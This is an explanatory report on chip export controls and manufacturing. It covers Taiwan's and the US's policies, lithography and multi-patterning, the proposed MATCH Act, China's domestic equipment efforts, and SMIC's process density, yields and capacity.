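That listing matters most for goods outside US jurisdiction. Many Taiwanese companies supply chemicals, factory equipment and cleanroom construction, and Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several were helping to build chip plants linked to Huawei. Taiwan can require permits for controlled goods from these suppliers even if the goods contain no American technology.

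Taiwan also limits where its companies can build advanced factories. It has long required their chip plants in mainland China to use older technology than their plants in Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes chips at 16 nm and 28 nm. In April 2025, Taiwan's legislature strengthened the government's power to block or set conditions on sensitive investments in any country. Later that year, officials described an "N-2" policy under which plants abroad, in the United States as well as China, would have to stay two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan.

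A third set of laws protects technical knowledge. In 2022 Taiwan made stealing "national core key technologies" for a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. The government's 2023 list includes chip manufacturing at 14 nm and below. In August 2025, prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's 2 nm secrets. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker that supplies TSMC, rather than a Chinese company.

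Chinese companies have more often tried to hire people who know chipmaking secrets. They need permission to operate in Taiwan, and some have used local or foreign front companies to recruit without it. In March 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. It alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary. Such investigations can make recruiting harder, but they can't stop an engineer from moving to China with years of experience.

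### How much is Taiwan's choice

The technology limits and the recruitment laws are largely Taiwan's own policy. They protect its companies and its lead over all competitors, including American ones. The refusal to make AI chips for Chinese designers is due much more to US policy. TSMC stopped working for Huawei in 2020 because of a US rule, although Taiwan's government had not prohibited the work.

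TSMC could hardly have refused to comply. It relies on American machines and software and gets about three quarters of its revenue from customers in North America. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for possible help against a Chinese attack. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, so Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military and might restrict some sales even without American pressure. But the exact limits, such as 30 billion transistors, come from BIS.

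### Tariffs and the Arizona plants

The United States also wants to depend less on Taiwan. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona plant in late 2024, using a 4 nm process. It plans to introduce more advanced processes there. In March 2025 it added $100 billion to its planned American investment, for a total of $165 billion.

The following month, President Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, later reduced to 20%. Chips were exempt while the Commerce Department considered separate duties on national security grounds. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that half of the chips America needs be made in the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that Taiwan had not agreed to such a split and would not.

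The United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal in January 2026. The United States would lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. During construction of an American chip plant, the company building it could import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the national security duties on chips. The US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February, but the chip duties are based on a different law.

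TSMC's Arizona plants do not help Chinese designers, since chips made there are directly subject to US export law. The plants could slowly weaken Taiwan's bargaining position. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will eventually be in Arizona, which would leave most of it in Taiwan. The first Nvidia Blackwell wafers made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

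### Whether chips protect Taiwan

Many Taiwanese see the industry as a "silicon shield". On this view, a war would cut off chips that China's economy needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. Critics of the Arizona plants worry that each one gives the United States less reason to do so, but Lutnick has argued that the United States can't reliably defend Taiwan if it depends on Taiwan for the chips in its weapons and industry.

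Export controls complicate the argument because the fewer advanced chips Chinese companies can get from Taiwan, the less they would lose if production there stopped. American AI developers would lose their main source of new processors, while Huawei could continue to use SMIC. China would still suffer badly, because it buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan and a war would disrupt most of its trade.

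If China captured TSMC's factories, it probably couldn't run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. But China could still change the balance in AI with a blockade that kept Taiwan's chips from reaching American companies.

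## Lithography and the other machines a chip factory needs

Lithography, the printing of circuits, largely determines how small a chip's features can be. SMIC and China's other chipmakers lack the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer because the Dutch government would not license the export. Chinese factories instead use the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and make up for the coarser printing with extra steps.

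### How a machine prints one layer

A modern chip has dozens of patterned layers, and the factory prints them one at a time. It first coats the wafer with photoresist. The lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The light changes the resist wherever it lands, and a developing liquid washes away the changed parts (or, with some resists, the unchanged ones). An etching machine then cuts into the material exposed in the gaps, and the factory strips off the remaining resist.

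A scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, each at most 26 by 33 mm (858 square millimeters). The H100's 814-square-millimeter die is close to the largest that a standard scanner can print in one piece. Each new layer has to line up with the ones below. Engineers call the alignment error "overlay", and on an advanced chip it can't be more than a few nanometers.

The transistors and the first layers of wiring have the finest features. The wires higher up are much thicker, so even factories with EUV machines use DUV for most layers.

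### How fine a line light can print

Light spreads out as it passes through the small openings in a mask. If two lines are too close together, their images blur into one. This formula gives the limit for a single exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. k1 cannot physically go below 0.25, and factories can get it down to about 0.28 with great effort.

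The best DUV machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nm and are "immersion" machines, which keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens focus light at steeper angles, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. The smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the lines are 80 nm apart, center to center.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it. The same calculation gives a half-pitch of about 11.5 nm, or lines 23 nm apart.

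Suppose a chip needs wires 32.5 nm apart, which is between the tightest wire spacing in TSMC's 7 nm process (about 40 nm) and its 5 nm process (about 28 nm). An EUV machine can print these wires in one exposure with a k1 of about 0.4, which leaves some room for error. An immersion DUV machine would need a k1 of 0.11 to print them in one exposure, which is impossible.

### Making finer lines in several rounds

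A factory can still build the wires with DUV by using multi-patterning. One way is to print every other line in one exposure and the lines between them in another, but any misalignment between the exposures leaves the lines unevenly spaced. Self-aligned patterning avoids this by growing the extra lines from the sides of the first ones. To get wires 32.5 nm apart, the factory goes through these steps:

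1. The scanner prints lines 130 nm apart, well within its ability, and an etching machine cuts them into a temporary layer. Engineers call these lines mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin, even film that covers the tops and sides of the mandrels.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the horizontal surfaces. This leaves a thin wall, called a spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
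4. Another etch removes the mandrels. There are now two spacers for every original line, 65 nm apart.
5. The factory transfers this pattern to a second temporary layer and repeats steps 2 to 4, using the new lines as mandrels. This leaves four lines for every original one, 32.5 nm apart.
6. The scanner prints further patterns that show where to cut the lines. The spacers run around the ends of the mandrels and form closed loops, so the factory has to cut them into separate wires.

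Stopping after step 4 is called self-aligned double patterning, and continuing through step 5 is called quadruple patterning. Double patterning wouldn't be enough here, because it would have to start with lines 65 nm apart, and the scanner can't print lines closer than about 80 nm. At best, double patterning produces lines 40 nm apart, which was enough for TSMC's first 7 nm chips, made without EUV.

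The extra steps make chips slower and more expensive to produce. Each cutting pattern needs its own mask and another pass through a scanner, and very closely spaced lines may need more than one cutting pattern. If a layer needs four exposures, a scanner that can expose 250 wafers an hour can finish that layer on only about 62 wafers an hour. The factory also needs more deposition and etching machines, and each wafer spends longer in production.

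The extra steps also create more opportunities for errors. If the mandrels are slightly too wide, the gaps between the final lines alternate between wide and narrow. A misplaced cut can sever the wrong wire. Small losses compound, so if 60 extra steps each ruined 0.5% of the dies, only 74% would survive. Designers also have less freedom, because spacers work best for straight, parallel lines of equal width.

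SMIC makes its most advanced chips with multi-patterning. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes the process as more expensive and lower-yielding than EUV, but good enough for Huawei to produce its Ascend AI chips.

### Inside an EUV machine

Generating EUV light is difficult. In ASML's machines, a nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into an extremely hot plasma that gives off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it toward the mask.

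Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Air absorbs it too, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum. The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick, and reflect only about 70% of the light that hits them. After eleven reflections, including one from the mask, about 2% remains. The source therefore has to be very powerful, or each wafer takes too long to expose.

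The mirrors have to be extremely smooth. If one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The machine also has to keep the tables holding the mask and the wafer synchronized to within about a nanometer as they move rapidly in opposite directions.

A newer "high-NA" EUV machine has a numerical aperture of 0.55, which by the same formula lets it print lines about 14 nm apart. It costs around 350 million euros, about twice as much as a standard EUV machine, according to heise online.

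ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in commercial production until 2018 and 2019. The company almost ran out of money during development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy shares in ASML and help pay for its research. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV scanner to market.

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys most of its parts from thousands of other companies. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that vaporize the tin, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes the light source. A competitor would have to match all of these parts and then persuade a chipmaker to help it find the faults in its machine. ASML's reliance on Cymer also gives the US government influence over a Dutch product.

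### What China could buy, and when

In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML from filling a Chinese order for an EUV machine. Chinese companies could still buy any DUV machine. In early 2023, a few months after issuing its own rules, the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands.

| Date | New restriction |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands blocks ASML's first EUV shipment to China. |
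| October 2022 | The US requires licenses for American tools going to advanced Chinese factories. |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licenses for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. |
| November 2023 | The US restricts two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced Chinese factories. |
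| September 2024 | The Netherlands brings those two models under its own licensing. |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds more measuring and inspection equipment. |

The NXT:1980i and the 2000i have the same theoretical resolution, since both use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The newer 2000i aligns layers more accurately, which makes multi-patterning more reliable. The original Dutch limit covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, and the 2023 US rule raised that to 2.4 nm. But a chipmaker can use a less accurate machine for the same work if it accepts more defective chips.

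Export license requirements still allow some sales. The Netherlands and Japan review applications individually, and factories making older types of chips can often get approval. A DUV machine bought for an older process could later help make advanced chips, and the exporter might never find out.

### Stockpiles and servicing

Restrictions often took effect months after they were announced, and Chinese companies used the time to buy machines. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running in China. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML machines that companies had stockpiled before the restrictions.

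Sales have since fallen. China provided about 16% of ASML's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report. Chinese chipmakers still buy many of the less advanced DUV models.

Scanners can last for decades, but only with regular recalibration, new parts and software updates. ASML's engineers do much of this work inside its customers' factories. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, but ASML has continued to service machines in China. A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on sales, would therefore affect machines that China already has.

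It is hard to predict how quickly those machines would deteriorate. Chinese engineers have years of experience with them and could take some apart for spares. Critics of a ban, in IO+'s summary, warn that Chinese chipmakers might respond by modifying and copying the scanners. Overlay, the alignment between successive patterns on a chip, would probably worsen early because it depends on constant calibration, and multi-patterning needs it to be precise.

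### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would end both the sales and the servicing. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. The original text, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), contains two separate restrictions.

The first would apply to all of China. It covers equipment that China can't make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and it names immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Chinese factories making older chips would lose access to these machines too.

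The second would deny nearly all equipment, parts and servicing to advanced Chinese chip factories and to any plant of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong (another foundry) or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would also cover Chinese toolmakers, many of which rely on foreign components. The bill defines servicing to include training, remote troubleshooting and software updates. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as TSMC's plant in Nanjing, would be exempt.

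The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, the US government would have to extend its own law to their equipment. ASML's DUV machines have generally fallen outside US law because of the usual 25% threshold for American content, which the bill would lower to zero. The bill would also cover machines containing chips presumed to have been made with American technology, which probably means almost every modern machine. US agencies could instead restrict the supply of essential American components.

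Supporters see the bill as fair to American toolmakers as well as useful against China. Senate Democrats presented it as a way to apply the controls uniformly to US and allied companies. FDD Action, an advocacy group quoted by IO+, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China will eventually use ASML's machines to build an industry that drives ASML out.

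ASML and the Dutch government oppose the bill. The Dutch cabinet says the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. According to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), ASML has argued that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment. Estimates of ASML's potential losses range from $1–1.5 billion in servicing revenue to $9 billion in total Chinese sales. China might also retaliate by restricting raw materials. Under decrees adopted this year, it could punish foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, which could leave ASML unable to obey both US and Chinese law.

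Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment to the bill removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which make deep holes in memory chips. On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

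Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes three measures on chip exports (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, says the MATCH Act is one of them and that Congress is on track to pass the controls within days. Both chambers still have to vote on the bill, and the president has to sign it. If it became law at the end of December with the original deadlines, the allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

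ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that presidents can undo BIS rules alone, but a future president could not undo these controls without Congress. The original bill would, however, expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

### China's own DUV machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has long been China's leading lithography company. CSIS says it makes some DUV tools and "i-line" machines, which use 365 nm light and suit much older chips. Even in the i-line market, SMEE has only about 4% of world sales.

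A second effort involves SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with links to Huawei. Its affiliate Yuliangsheng built an immersion DUV machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025. Tom's Hardware compared the machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in the late 2000s, and reported that the goal was to use domestic machines on production lines from 2027.

In July 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a Chinese company had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Potkin's source identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned firm that has taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported days later that the company had delivered the first five machines,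 which factories were testing.

The news surprised investors, and ASML's shares fell by about 8% that day. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts the news with a forecast made a month earlier by the AI Futures Project, which didn't expect commercial-scale production of these machines in China until the mid-2030s. ASML had 98.7% of the market at the time.

The two don't necessarily conflict, since five machines in testing are a long way from commercial scale. Potkin's source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase similarly said that a chipmaker needs a scanner that stays accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers. Even if all 25 planned machines worked well, they would be less than a tenth of the number ASML's customers in China already have.

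Printing 28 nm chips is also easier than multi-patterning at 7 nm, where overlay matters much more. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 in its headline as the date for a viable Chinese scanner that can make 7 nm chips. That may be too pessimistic, given how quickly the first machines arrived. Still, Chinese factories will probably depend on their ASML machines for years, so a servicing ban would matter most if it came soon.

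### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), the team finished the machine in early 2025. It could produce EUV light but had made no working chips. The government's target for making working chips on it was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

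Former ASML engineers, some using false names, worked on the machine. The team used parts salvaged from older ASML equipment or bought through intermediaries. Huawei coordinated the companies and research institutes involved. Around 100 recent graduates took ASML components apart and reassembled them to learn how they worked. The mirrors remained a serious problem because Chinese suppliers couldn't match Zeiss's precision.

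These details come from unnamed sources. Asia Times notes that the Global Times, a Chinese state-aligned newspaper, criticized Reuters for relying on them but didn't deny that the laboratory existed.

Nobody has publicly reported working chips from the machine since then. The main news has been about light sources. Asia Times reported that a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology produces about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with nearly 600 for ASML's best. It uses an electrical discharge as well as a laser, and some analysts doubt that this method can reach much higher power. In an experiment, another team, led by former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converted 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable EUV light. The commercial standard is about 5.5%.

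In October 2026, a Chinese startup called Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that 90% of its components are domestic and that the company expects to commercialize it in three to five years. If a 600-watt source could expose 200 wafers an hour, a 15-watt source could expose about 5, and the light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

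South Korean experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China publicizes its prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export controls are pointless. Ahn also had not heard of anyone using the domestic DUV machine that China announced a few years earlier for mass production.

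ASML took about 17 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China should be faster, because it knows that the technology works and has engineers who helped build it. If China took half as long, its chipmakers would have usable machines around 2033. The 2028 target allows three years. Mass production by then seems very unlikely, though a few demonstration chips are possible.

China has also promoted a machine that draws circuits with a beam of electrons instead of EUV light. CSIS explains that the beam has to trace the pattern point by point, so it is much too slow for mass-producing AI chips, though it is useful for research and for making masks.

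### Etching, deposition and the rest

Chinese companies compete much better in other types of equipment. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Before the controls tightened, it was only 10% to 15%. Much of this equipment probably goes to factories making older chips.

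| Type of equipment | Foreign leaders | Chinese suppliers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Aishengna | Very small; first immersion machines in testing |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | About 40% of China's market |
| Thin-film deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech | About 40% of China's market |
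| Furnaces | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric | Naura | 60% of those on SMIC's 28 nm production, from Naura alone |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Skyverse | Small |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Subsidiaries of state-owned CETC | Small |

Naura, based in Beijing, is China's largest chip equipment company. It sells furnaces and machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, so a factory can buy much of an older-generation production line from it. AMEC, a Shanghai company founded by veterans of American toolmakers, specializes in etching. TSMC used some of its machines in 5 nm production.

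Etching and deposition machines are difficult to build, but several companies make them, and neither needs anything like Zeiss's mirrors. Multi-patterning increases demand for both, because each round of spacers requires more deposition and etching. China's lack of EUV has therefore created business for Naura and AMEC. Foreign machines are still better at the most demanding steps, especially depositing films only a few atoms thick and etching very deep, narrow holes.

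Inspection machines are a more serious weakness. They search wafers for tiny defects and measure whether the layers line up. KLA has more than half of the world market. A factory can run without the best inspection machines, but its engineers will take longer to find out why chips fail, so yields improve more slowly. The problem is worse for a factory that relies on multi-patterning.

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Chinese companies make some, but American suppliers lead, particularly in high-energy models.

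Factories also need a constant supply of photoresist, which China buys mostly from Japan. James puts Chinese suppliers' share of the resist for immersion DUV at under 1%. Photoresist usually lasts less than a year in storage, so China can't build a large reserve of it as it did with scanners. If Japan cut off sales, Chinese factories could run short within months, even if all their ASML machines still worked.

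## What SMIC can make without the newest machines

SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips using only DUV machines. Its best process fits about as many transistors into a square millimeter as one that TSMC introduced in 2020. But the chips use much more power than the best foreign ones, and SMIC probably has to discard more of them. It also can't make enough for all the Chinese companies that want them.

### From N+1 to N+3

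SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, and one of its first products on that process was a modest phone processor for Huawei, the Kirin 710A. SMIC publishes little about its later processes, which it calls N+1, N+2 and N+3, so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying products and cutting open the chips inside.

| Process | First known product | Known chips |
|---|---|---|
| N+1 | 2021 | A Bitcoin-mining chip |
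| N+2 | 2023 | Huawei's Kirin 9000S, 9010 and 9020 phone chips, and Ascend AI chips |
| N+3 | 2025 | Kirin 9030 |
| N+3 and N+2, stacked | 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro |

Huawei released the Kirin 9000S in August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. The chip surprised many people who had expected the controls to keep Huawei out of high-end phones. Its manufacturing process was still less advanced than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made at 5 nm.

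There have been repeated reports that SMIC was about to reach 5 nm too. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was preparing lines in Shanghai to make 5 nm chips for Huawei. But TechInsights, the Canadian firm that found TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips, later found that the Kirin 9020 and a 2025 laptop processor were still made with N+2. When Huawei launched the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, analysts again wondered whether it was a 5 nm chip.

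### Two teardowns of the Kirin 9030

In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process used to make the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone as N+3, a shrunken version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. The firm cut through the chip, photographed the cross-sections with an electron microscope and measured the structures. It found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm class, a more generous summary of the same findings.

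The research firm SemiAnalysis did a second teardown in its own laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 is also an improved 7 nm process, but TSMC can use EUV machines for it, so the comparison gives some idea of how much the export controls hold SMIC back.

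The team cut thin slices in two perpendicular directions through the logic and memory of both chips and measured them with an electron microscope. It estimated density with a standard formula that combines the areas of two common building blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a larger circuit that stores one bit (40%). The estimate reflects the density the process can achieve, but a real chip's average density also depends on its design.

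| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest metal pitch | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Patterning for those wires | Quadruple | Double |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a row of logic | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per square millimeter | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

SMIC matched the density of TSMC's N6 process without EUV, partly by printing finer wires and partly by packing the layout more tightly. For example, it places some electrical contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do in N6.

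Quadruple patterning is slower and more error-prone than double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of logic building blocks in the parts of the Kirin they examined, while TSMC offers N6 customers a compact set and a faster one. Chinese designers may therefore have fewer ways to trade size for speed.

### Why a tight pitch does not mean parity

Intel's newest process, 18A, had a wire pitch of 36 nm in its first laptop processors, so SMIC's tightest wires are about 10% closer together. This doesn't make SMIC's N+3 process more advanced. Ahmad and Wagner put its transistor density 38% below that of the compact version of 18A. techsoda, in *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, wrongly reported the difference in wire spacing as the Kirin having 10% higher transistor density than Intel's chip.

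The 32.5 nm figure describes only the lowest layer of wiring, which connects transistors within a small block. Density also depends on the size of the transistors and on the wiring layers above. Intel has moved the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front, so the wires there don't need to be packed as tightly. SMIC has no such technology in production. Intel also uses a newer type of transistor, whose gate controls the current better because it surrounds the channel.

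The gap is larger in energy use than in density. In a test of whole-number calculations, the Kirin 9030's fastest core drew 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores was 20% faster and drew 1 watt, so it did more than five times as much work per unit of energy. Even Apple's fast core from 2020, which TSMC made at 5 nm, was 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

SMIC's process is only part of the reason Huawei's processors trail Apple's. Apple is also very good at designing processors, and Huawei's fastest core does about as much per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021. Still, a better process would let Huawei fit more transistors into each core and run them at the same speed on a lower voltage. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so even a small reduction saves a lot of energy. In a data center with thousands of AI chips, less efficient chips mean higher electricity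 and cooling costs.

SMIC can probably still improve its processes without EUV machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a hypothetical N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on more layers, so N+4 would probably take longer to develop than N+3 did. Ahmad and Wagner think a later process with power connections on the back of the chip could reach 164 million, but it would cost much more than rivals' processes of similar density. These are engineering estimates, and SMIC hasn't announced either process.

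### How defects affect yield

Even a good design is of little use if most of the dies fail. In the simplest model of yield, defects fall on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a die:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the die's area in square centimeters, and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. The table applies the formula to a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030 and an AI chip about the size of Huawei's Ascend 910B. The defect densities are illustrative, since SMIC does not publish its own.

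| Die | Yield at D = 0.2 | Yield at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 140 mm² | 76% | 50% |
| AI chip, 665 mm² | 26% | 4% |

The AI chip has nearly five times the area of the phone chip, so making one without a defect is like making almost five neighboring phone chips without a defect. A foundry can therefore make phone chips at a reasonable cost when its AI chips are still very expensive. A teardown that finds a good chip in a phone is weak evidence of how many AI chips the same process can produce.

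Real yields of large chips are usually better than this. Defects tend to cluster on some dies, which leaves more of the others with none. Designers also include spare circuits, or sell a chip with its faulty cores switched off. This is fairly easy with AI chips because they consist largely of identical cores.

### Published estimates of SMIC's yield

SMIC and Huawei don't disclose yields, so the public figures come mostly from unnamed people in the industry. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on its most advanced processes was less than a third of TSMC's. That November, Reuters reported yields of about 50% for the Ascend 910B and 20% for the newer 910C. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Huawei's goal was 60%.

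If the last report referred to single dies of 665 square millimeters with no faulty cores allowed, the formula would imply a big improvement, with defects falling from about 0.24 to 0.14 per square centimeter. But Huawei probably accepts some faulty cores, in which case there were more defects than the formula implies.

The estimates are also hard to compare. The 910C combines two dies, so its yield may include failures in packaging as well as in SMIC's factory. Some of these processors also contained dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, and the reports don't separate them from SMIC's. All the figures predate N+3. A yield of 20% to 50% for large AI dies is a reasonable summary of the reports from late 2024 and early 2025, but SMIC has had almost two years since then to improve.

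### Capacity, prices and profits

凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports that SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 34% from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, and profit attributable to its shareholders more than doubled to $428 million. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, up from 93.7% in the second quarter. SMIC expected revenue to keep growing in the fourth quarter, but its gross margin to fall from 29.9% to between 26% and 28%.

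SMIC has also raised prices. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) says US sanctions have given the company a captive market in Chinese AI firms. According to 凤凰网财经, average revenue per 8-inch (200 mm) equivalent wafer was about $1,008 in the third quarter, up 11% from a year earlier, though part of the increase came from a change in product mix. That is equivalent to about $2,270 for a 300 mm wafer, the size used for advanced chips, but advanced wafers cost far more than this average. In its 2024 report, the Financial Times said SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes.

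Most of SMIC's business is in older technology. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpectedly high revenue to demand for AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. These chips are not AI processors, but data centers need many of them, so SMIC can profit from the AI boom without making more Ascends.

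SMIC reports a total capacity of 1.12 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or roughly 500,000 wafers at 300 mm, but doesn't say how much of this is for 7 nm. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. If SMIC has met both targets, its 7 nm capacity would be about 100,000 wafers a month by now.

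That seems too high. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that TSMC charged about $9,350 for a 7 nm wafer. At that price, 100,000 wafers a month would earn SMIC $2.8 billion a quarter, nearly 90% of its revenue. Even 50,000 would earn $1.4 billion, or 44%. SMIC's actual output at 7 nm is therefore probably 50,000 wafers a month or less, unless Huawei pays unusually low prices or some of the production doesn't appear in SMIC's accounts. New capacity can also take many months to reach full output.

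### Competition for SMIC's lines

Many Chinese companies now design AI chips, and most need SMIC to make them. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this dependence on SMIC a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the companies' ability to design chips. They wrote in July, before the November rule stopped some Chinese designers from using TSMC's 7 nm process. Those designers probably now want SMIC's wafers too.

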